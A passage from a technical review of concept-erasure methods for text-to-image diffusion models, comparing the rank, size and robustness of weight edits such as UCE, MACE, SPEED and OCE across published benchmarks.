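Fusion keeps each adapter's column bᵢ and replaces its row dᵢᵀ with dᵢᵀAᵢN⁻¹. The new row depends on how the adapter responded to its own target, and N⁻¹ reduces the adapter's response to the retained embeddings and the other targets. The last term in the brackets partly reverses the first stage's effect on retained concepts.

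The adapters contribute at most 100 directions, whether MACE fuses them or takes a weighted sum. Compared with the weighted sum, fusion nearly doubled the share of retained celebrities who stayed recognizable, but erased the targets somewhat less well. Focusing the training on late denoising steps then improved both retention and erasure, again without raising the 100-direction limit. The whole MACE update may have a much higher rank, because the first stage edits the words around each name. Eight such words for each of 100 targets would make 800 embeddings, enough to fill all 768 text directions.

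### Editing in the space that retained concepts leave free

UCE and MACE both balance erasure against preservation in a least-squares problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, instead forbid any change to the retained embeddings. They stack these as the columns of a matrix C₀ and restrict the rows of the update to vectors at right angles to all of them. Such vectors form the null space, whose dimension is

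$$768-\mathrm{rank}(C_0).$$

A list of 100 retained celebrities leaves at least 668 of the 768 dimensions free. But for artistic styles, Li and colleagues start from a list of 1,734 artists, which could span all 768 and leave none free for an edit. A common workaround is to treat directions with small singular values as free, though the edit can then slightly disturb the retained concepts.

SPEED shortens the list instead. It computes an erasing update with no retained concepts, measures how far that update moves each name on the list, and keeps only the names that move more than average. It then adds ten slightly altered copies of the names it kept and filters these too. The alterations lie along the direction that the weight matrix shrinks most, so a copy gives nearly the same output as the original. Because they all use one direction, the copies add at most one dimension to the protected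 space in each matrix. Finally, SPEED requires the outputs for the start-of-prompt marker and the empty prompt to stay exactly the same.

When Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh, the average FID for four other artists was 50.43 with the basic null-space method. Fixing the outputs for the marker and the empty prompt reduced it to 48.17, filtering the list reduced it to 38.02, and adding the copies reduced it to 29.35. Van Gogh's CLIP score also fell, from 27.20 to 26.29, so the better preservation didn't come from a weaker edit. UCE's average FID in the same test was 44.46, which is better than the basic null-space method with its full list.

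Li and colleagues then erased 10, 50 and 100 celebrities, with 100 others to retain.

| Method | Retained, 10 targets (%) | Retained, 50 targets (%) | Retained, 100 targets (%) | Erased celebrities recognized, 100 targets (%) | Captions, 100 targets (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.66 | 89.66 | 89.66 | 90.18 | – |
| SPEED | 89.09 | 88.48 | 85.54 | 5.87 | 44.97 |
| MACE | 87.73 | 84.31 | 80.20 | 4.80 | 50.41 |
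| UCE | 71.19 | 31.94 | 20.92 | 0.00 | 185.46 |
| SPM | 51.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 63.20 |

These FID values measure the difference between pictures from before and after the edit, so they can't be compared with those in the artist test. UCE's perfect erasure is a sign of collapse, since its CLIP score on ordinary captions also fell from 26.53 to 13.49.

SPEED's update contains the factor

$$W_0\,(C_*-C_1)\,C_1^\top ,$$

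where the columns of C₁ are the target embeddings and those of C_* are their replacements. With 100 targets, its rank is therefore at most 100, the same limit as for UCE and for 100 SPM adapters in one layer. At that limit, one method kept 85.54% of the retained celebrities recognizable, another kept 20.92%, and the third kept none. SPEED does have one advantage over UCE here that is unrelated to the null space, because it changes only the value matrices and leaves the keys alone.

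### Protecting the strongest directions

The method in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* also protects retained concepts from its update. The first projection maps the target's embedding onto a subspace of safe concepts to find a replacement. This step is optional, and the main tests used a single replacement word instead. The second projection restricts the update to the null space of the retained embeddings.

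For one target c with replacement c*, let c_⊥ be the part of c at right angles to every retained embedding. The update is

$$\Delta W=W_0(c^*-c)\,\frac{c_\perp^\top}{\lVert c_\perp\rVert^2},\qquad \lVert\Delta W\rVert_F=\frac{\lVert W_0(c^*-c)\rVert}{\lVert c_\perp\rVert}.$$

The update always has rank one, but its size depends on how much of the target lies outside the retained space. If c has length one and c_⊥ has length 0.1, the update must be ten times as large as it would be with no overlap. In the earlier two-dimensional UCE example, moving the retained vector closer to the target shortened c_⊥ from 0.8 to 0.28, which is why the side effect on the unlisted vector grew. If c_⊥ is zero, no edit can erase the target and leave every retained embedding unchanged.

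When the retained list is long, Zhang and colleagues suggest protecting only the k directions with the largest singular values. They prove that the output for any retained embedding p then changes by a limited amount:

$$\lVert\Delta W\,p\rVert\le\lVert Z\rVert\,\sigma_{k+1}.$$

Here ‖Z‖ is the largest factor by which the update stretches a vector, and σ_{k+1} is the largest singular value among the unprotected directions. Lowering k constrains the edit less, so it can be smaller, but leaves more of the retained concepts unprotected. The bound depends on ‖Z‖ and σ_{k+1}, and the rank of the update doesn't appear in it.

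Zhang and colleagues compared their method, double projection, with UCE on FLUX by erasing ten objects one at a time. Concepts that should have stayed the same had an average LPIPS of 0.058 with double projection and 0.118 with UCE, and an average FID of 8.73 and 14.08 respectively. Double projection was better on every object except the tench, a fish. It also left the erased object recognizable in 1.0% of pictures, compared with 23.9% for UCE. Both methods make rank-one updates for a single embedding, so rank can't explain these differences. The formula extends to several targets, but the experiments don't test this.

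### Rotating the weights

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* attributes the problem to adding any matrix to the weights. Doing so changes the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them, and the paper argues that a model's general ability depends on those angles. Its method, OCE, instead multiplies the weights by an orthogonal matrix P, which preserves the lengths and the angles.

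The idea goes back to *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning* (2023), in which a small network could reconstruct images almost perfectly from the directions of its weight vectors but not from their lengths. The OCE paper repeats the argument with the key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Halving all the weights barely affected pictures of a cat. Slightly rotating a whole layer changed the cat into something else, and rotating each column separately ruined the image.

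Halving a matrix W adds −½W to it, an update with the same rank as W and half its size. So an update can be very large and have full rank yet do little damage. This is only one demonstration with one concept, but it is evidence against any simple rule that predicts damage from rank or size.

For a single target, OCE looks for the P that minimizes

$$\lVert PWC_1-WC_*\rVert_F^2+\lVert PWC_0-WC_0\rVert_F^2,\qquad P^\top P=I .$$

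This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has a known solution. One forms the matrix

$$M=W\,(C_*C_1^\top+C_0C_0^\top)\,W^\top ,$$

takes its singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ, and sets P = UVᵀ.

The paper doesn't give the rank of the resulting change, but one can work it out from ΔW = PW − W = (P − I)W. For a rotation by an angle θ in a plane,

$$P-I=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta-1&-\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta&\cos\theta-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

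The determinant is 2(1 − cos θ), which is zero only when there is no rotation. So if W has full rank, even the simplest rotation changes it by a matrix of rank two, whereas UCE needs only a rank-one change for the same target.

The retained concepts usually spread the rotation over many more directions. Choose axes along which the retained part of M is diagonal, with entries m₁, m₂ and so on. Let b be the layer's output for the target and a its output for the replacement. For a small rotation, P is approximately I + Ω, with

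$$\Omega_{ij}=\frac{a_ib_j-b_ia_j}{m_i+m_j}.$$

If all the m's are equal, Ω has rank two and the rotation stays in the plane of a and b. If they differ, as they would for real captions, Ω can have full rank. Erasing one concept could then require an update to a key matrix of rank 320, 640 or 768, depending on the layer. Most of these directions might carry only a tiny share of the change, but each still adds one to the rank.

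When erasing many targets, OCE moves the whole subspace of target outputs instead of matching each target to its replacement. This version can also reflect vectors. If a target direction g is perpendicular to the replacement and the erasing term outweighs the retained one, the best P may reverse the output along g, giving P = I − 2ggᵀ, which is a rank-one change. The edit for 100 celebrities could therefore have a rank of about 100 or several hundred, depending on details largely unrelated to the celebrities.

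The OCE paper compares the methods on the same lists of 100 erased and 100 retained celebrities that Li and colleagues used.

| Method | Erased celebrities recognized (%) | Retained celebrities recognized (%) | Captions (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 99.17 | 97.51 | – |
| OCE | 3.44 | 94.42 | 18.33 |
| SPEED | 5.21 | 92.67 | 18.40 |
| MACE | 8.02 | 91.60 | 20.92 |
| UCE | 58.67 | 76.79 | 28.07 |

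OCE's lead over SPEED is small, and SPEED's update has a rank of at most 100. That weakens the claim that additive updates are themselves the problem. OCE also protects the token embeddings of 30,000 MS-COCO captions, and without that protection its caption FID rose to 22.76. Like MACE, it therefore has an advantage on tests that use MS-COCO.

In the test by Li and colleagues, UCE erased every celebrity and wrecked the model, while here it left most of the targets recognizable. Both papers report using the official code with its default settings. They used different replacement words, "person" in one and "celebrity" in the other, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the gap. A different balance between the erasing and preserving terms could produce it without changing the rank limit of 100.

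### Rank, size and overlap

The size of the update matters when the rank stays fixed. In another experiment on 100 celebrities, Lu and colleagues trained MACE's adapters on the value matrices alone and varied the number of training steps.

| Training steps | Erased celebrities recognized (%) | Retained celebrities recognized (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.39 | 82.37 |
| 5 | 12.72 | 80.45 |
| 10 | 10.47 | 77.81 |
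| 25 | 3.28 | 62.74 |
| 50 | 0.77 | 38.65 |

The adapters have rank one throughout. Longer training does more damage and presumably makes the adapters larger. But training the keys and values together for 50 steps gave a far better balance, with 4.31% and 84.56%, so size doesn't fully explain the damage.

Overlap between targets and retained concepts explains more of the results. UCE's damage to retained concepts requires some overlap, as does the rank-one damage in Zhang and colleagues' theorem. Li and colleagues offer a proof that UCE always changes its retained concepts by more than some positive amount, but the proof misses the case without overlap. For example, if W is the identity matrix, the target is (1, 0) and the only retained vector is (0, 1), UCE leaves the retained vector unchanged.

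SPM's gate switches an adapter off for unrelated prompts, which makes it possible to separate the effects of overlap and rank almost directly. With 50 celebrities erased, the gated model's CLIP score on ordinary captions was 26.32, close to the original model's 26.53. Without the gate, the score was 16.22, even though the trained adapters can be the same in both cases. But the gated model produced only noise for retained celebrities, whose prompts resemble those for the erased ones.

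Adjusting a single direction can also reduce the damage. CARE, the method in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, adjusts the target's direction to account for what it shares with retained concepts. The paper compares CARE with AdaVD, an earlier method that also works on value vectors. When erasing Picasso, both methods gave a CLIP score of 26.99 for the target, but CARE had a lower FID than AdaVD for Caravaggio (4.36 versus 7.05) and Andy Warhol (7.53 versus 9.38).

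If overlap causes most of the damage, the concepts most closely related to the target should be damaged most. Zhang and colleagues credit *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) with finding that erasing a concept mainly affects a small group of related ones. Overlap is harder to avoid with a long list of targets, because each target has its own related concepts. Rank also grows with the list, but in the comparisons at 100 targets, some methods preserved almost everything and others almost nothing under the same limit on rank.

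## Tests of whether a small edit removes a concept or blocks its name

Most of the experiments so far count an edit as successful when a prompt that names the target no longer produces it. Such an edit may have removed the concept, so that no input makes the model draw it, or it may have blocked the name, so that the word no longer leads to the picture even though the model could still draw it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between destruction-based removal, which makes the model unlikely to produce the target whatever the input, and guidance-based avoidance, which steers the model elsewhere when it is prompted for the target.

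The rank of an edit that only blocks a concept's name describes just the link between the word and the picture. An edit that removes the concept has to cover every way the model can draw it, so its rank might be related to the concept's dimensionality.

UCE's edit for a single name is a clear case of blocking, because it is equivalent to a rank-one change in the text embeddings. Such a change can lose at most one of the 768 directions, and with UCE's artificial retained vectors it would do so only by coincidence. Unless that happens, every signal that could reach the image network before the edit can still reach it from some embedding, though perhaps not from one that an ordinary prompt produces.

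### What plain prompts miss

Researchers have often recovered concepts from models that seemed to have lost them. To measure this, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues erased ten objects and three painting styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested the edited models with plain prompts, with inputs found by an automated search, and with visual information in place of a name. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the target. The last column gives the accuracy on unrelated concepts.

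| Method | Plain prompts | Strongest search | Visual information | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 70.4 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 52.2 |

RECE is a closed-form extension of UCE. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the target less likely. Task Vector trains a copy to make the target more likely, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

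With plain prompts, all six methods look successful. The search brought the target back in most of UCE's pictures, so UCE had mainly blocked the name. ESD-x did almost as badly, even though it retrains entire cross-attention matrices with no limit on rank, so low rank can't be the whole explanation. The search succeeded half as often against ESD-u, which also has no limit on rank but changes other parts of the U-Net. In these tests, the location of an edit seems to matter more than its rank.

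A sufficiently powerful search might supply the concept itself instead of finding it in the model. The same search recovered almost nothing after gradient ascent, which is some evidence against this. However, gradient ascent also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, so the model may have become worse at generating images in general. None of the six methods both resisted the search and preserved unrelated concepts, which would have been the best evidence of clean removal.

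Lu, Kriplani and colleagues also looked at what the edited models drew instead. As the strength of the edits increased, pictures from gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to converge on one substitute, while ESD's became more varied, as though the model had been given no particular subject. This test doesn't suit UCE, which is designed to map the name to a chosen replacement.

### Thousands of prompts for one concept

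An edit that only blocks a concept's name may still cover enough prompts to stop most users from generating the concept. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested seven erasure methods on 33 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.5. A language model wrote about 10,000 prompts for each concept. For violence, it listed themes such as war and murder, then combined up to three of them in each prompt. The table gives the percentage of pictures that still contained the target concept.

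| Category | Unedited model | UCE | MACE | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 62.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 8.5 |
| Characters and other intellectual property | 68.3 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Artists' styles | 63.8 | 36.3 | 19.6 | 9.8 |
| Unsafe content | 64.7 | 60.3 | 34.4 | 34.3 |

UCE hid celebrities almost perfectly but had almost no effect on unsafe content. Moon and colleagues suspect that unsafe content is hard to erase because so many keywords can produce it. If so, a closed-form edit would need a longer list of embeddings, and therefore usually a higher rank, even if all those keywords led to the same few directions inside the image network. Unsafe content may also have more dimensions than a face does, but these results can't separate the two explanations.

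Moon and colleagues also translated prompts into five European languages. UCE still hid celebrities, but this is an easy test because a celebrity's name is usually the same in Spanish and French. Unsafe content is a better test because the words change in translation. MACE had nearly halved the rate of unsafe pictures in English, but on the translated prompts its rate was 35.4%, compared with 32.2% for the unedited model. ESD halved the rate on both English and translated prompts. MACE's edit therefore seems to depend heavily on the English words, although it also damaged ordinary pictures, and that damage could have misled the classifier.

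Methods that hid the target more thoroughly tended to do more damage to other concepts. Before any edit, eight of ten pictures for "a photo of a banana" were recognizable as bananas. Erasing Pikachu reduced that number to six with UCE, four with MACE, two with ESD and one with RECELER, an adapter-based method that left the fewest targets visible overall.

### Indirect prompts on newer models

*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) tested versions of FLUX edited to remove nudity. It measured the percentage of pictures that the detector NudeNet scored above 0.45 for nudity. The Ring-16 and Ring-77 sets contain prompts that a program composed to evoke nudity indirectly. I2P is a standard set of prompts associated with inappropriate images.

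| Method | Ring-16 | Ring-77 | I2P | Ordinary captions (CLIP score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited FLUX | 88.42 | 87.37 | 4.49 | 0.308 |
| UCE | 65.26 | 62.11 | 3.27 | 0.309 |
| ESD | 41.05 | 32.63 | 2.93 | 0.307 |
| HiRM | 37.89 | 44.21 | 3.23 | 0.308 |
| EraseAnything | 29.47 | 26.32 | 2.64 | 0.305 |
| Concept Ablation | 11.58 | 6.32 | 1.83 | 0.302 |

The Ring percentages are all multiples of 1/95, which suggests that each set has 95 pictures. On Ring-16, UCE left 62 pictures flagged and Concept Ablation left 11.

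These edits differ greatly in size. UCE changes only the first layers that process the text. Lee, Kim and Hwang's method, HiRM, trains only one block of FLUX's CLIP text encoder. ESD and Concept Ablation train the same parts of the transformer as EraseAnything. The table doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because the methods also have different training goals. Those goals clearly matter, since ESD left more than three times as many Ring-16 pictures flagged as Concept Ablation did, even though both train the same parts.

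UCE seems to be a weak edit on FLUX in general, rather than one that blocked the word "nudity" and failed because the indirect prompts avoided it. UCE reduced the rate by about a quarter on both Ring-16 and I2P. Ziv and Sharif also found only a small effect with 1,000 openly explicit prompts, where UCE lowered FLUX's rate from 25.6% to 21.1%.

Lee, Kim and Hwang also combined HiRM with EraseAnything, which reduced the Ring-16 rate to 3.16%. If the two edits had acted independently, the rate would have been about 12.6%. Each edit evidently suppressed something the other had left, so neither had removed nudity on its own.

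Good results on indirect prompts don't establish removal either. BLOCK, the method in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, replaces a layer between the text encoder and the image network to redirect the target's features, and leaves the image network unchanged. On FLUX, BLOCK and UCE did about equally well with I2P prompts. BLOCK reduced detections from 605 to 153, and UCE reduced them to 173. With indirect prompts made by the same published procedure as the Ring sets, BLOCK lowered the success rate from 28.43% to 15.62%, and UCE only to 24.45%. BLOCK covers more ways of asking for the target than UCE does, but it still only changes the text features that reach the image network.

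Results from different papers can't be pooled. The rate for unedited FLUX on this type of prompt was 88.42% in one paper and 28.43% in the other. Detectors also give different results. Ziv and Sharif found that, after ESD's edit to FLUX, NudeNet flagged 5.7% of pictures and another common checker flagged 32.5%.

### Harder tests at different ranks

The best experiment would be to train the same edit at several ranks and try to recover the concept after each one. The published rank sweeps, including the one by Tu and colleagues and the one on Mickey Mouse, don't do this. A rank-one edit might pass their tests even if a higher-rank edit would resist recovery better.

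Unlike UCE, RECE repeatedly finds embeddings that still produce the target and edits those too, so its update can have a higher rank. In the tests by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, the strongest search had a recovery rate of 71.2% with UCE and 58.2% with RECE, and a second search had rates of 26.8% and 7.2%. PARSE, which edits value vectors, also became harder to reverse when it removed extra directions. Both methods chose the extra directions because they still led to the target, so the gain may come from that choice rather than from the number of directions.

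*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) varied the number of adversarial training prompts, which changes how much of the target the edit covers. Raising the number to 16 made the edit more robust but distorted more of the other concepts. Gong and colleagues argue that rewording a prompt makes a fixed erasing direction easier to bypass, because the wording changes while the meaning stays the same. That would be a reason to use more directions, or an edit that adapts to the prompt, even for a concept with few dimensions.

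### Successful edits in language models

Research on language models has tested a related inference, that a model stores a fact in the place where an edit can change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. It located the facts with causal tracing, a method that adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris", so that the model loses the right answer. The method then restores the original internal vectors at a few layers and measures how far the answer's probability recovers. A large recovery means that those layers carry information about the fact.

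They then used ROME, which makes a rank-one change to one matrix in one layer, to replace each fact with a false one. Tracing didn't predict where ROME would succeed, as it should have if editing worked best where the model stored the fact. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

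Hase and colleagues also tried to erase facts by making the true answer less likely, which is closer to concept erasure. Across all their editing tasks and methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up in others. They hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) reports an even more misleading case in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, the units that move information between words. Earlier work had picked out 16 heads as the apparent location of truthfulness. A simple edit worked much better at those heads than at random ones, which looked like good evidence for that location. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best rank-one edit they could find for each set, random heads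 often did just as well. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five matched the result of training across all the layers. Taken at face value, each of those five edits would locate truthfulness in a different head.

These studies are about where language models store information, rather than how many dimensions a concept has in an image generator. Hase and colleagues also warn that their results come from short factual prompts and may not hold for larger models. The reasoning still applies to concepts in image generators, because an edit only has to override a concept at one point on the way to the output, however many directions represent it elsewhere. In SuPLoRA's experiments, random input directions erased celebrities about as well as trained ones, which suggests that this happens in image models too.

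### Parts that promote or suppress a concept

Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, looked inside the image network itself. They estimated how much each weight contributes to a concept. If J measures how strongly the model expresses the concept, setting weight wᵢ to zero lowers J by approximately

$$w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}.$$

A weight promotes the concept if its value is positive and suppresses it if the value is negative. The estimate treats the effects of different weights as additive, which is reasonable only when the edit changes few of them.

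One method for erasing an object from Stable Diffusion 1.4 is to zero the 0.1% of weights in the U-Net's linear layers that promote it most strongly. Averaged over ten objects, this cut recognition of the erased object from 78.2% to 1.8%, and of the other objects from 78.2% to 71.2%. By contrast, zeroing the weights that suppress an object raised the share of pictures with a recognizable cassette player from 7.2% to 27.6%, and with a recognizable chain saw from 69.0% to 98.2%. The unedited model could evidently draw these objects better than it usually did.

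Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a small number of weights hold the knowledge of a concept. The language-model results are a reason for caution, because changing a small set of weights can disrupt a concept even if those weights don't contain it. The recovery tests are also evidence against complete removal. Automated searches brought churches back in 40% and 48% of attempts, compared with 50% and 60% for UCE. They brought parachutes back slightly more often with this method than with UCE.

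An update that changes so few weights can still have a high rank. In a row of 1,280 weights, 0.1% is about one weight. If the deleted weights are in different columns, the update can have a rank in the hundreds, or even full rank.

### When blocking is enough

A company that runs an image generator may argue that it doesn't need to remove a concept, such as a celebrity's face, from the model if users can't get the service to generate it.

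This is a good argument when the company keeps the weights on its own servers, users can send only text, and the target has few names. UCE's results for celebrities come close to this case. Only 0.1% of pictures showed the target, even with prompts optimized by an automated search. The edit took about six seconds, and UCE had the best average ranking across the measures in the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*. Lee, Kim and Hwang likewise intend their method for models that a provider or platform controls.

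Even then, the company has to test the system it deploys. Users can try a prompt more than once. Ziv and Sharif found that after ESD's edit to Stable Diffusion 3.5, 8.2% of pictures contained nudity, but 26.5% of prompts produced at least one such picture in five tries. The protection can also be weaker on a faster version of the model. EraseAnything lowered the nudity rate from 24.3% to 14.8% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, but only from 32.3% to 29.9% on its fast version, Turbo.

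The argument is weaker for broad categories, which users can describe in many ways, and for services that accept pictures as well as text. In the tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, visual information brought back the target in 42.7% of UCE's pictures. The argument is weakest when a company releases the weights, since anyone who has them can change the model. BLOCK is harder to detach than an external filter because it replaces a layer the model needs, but the image network behind that layer remains intact.
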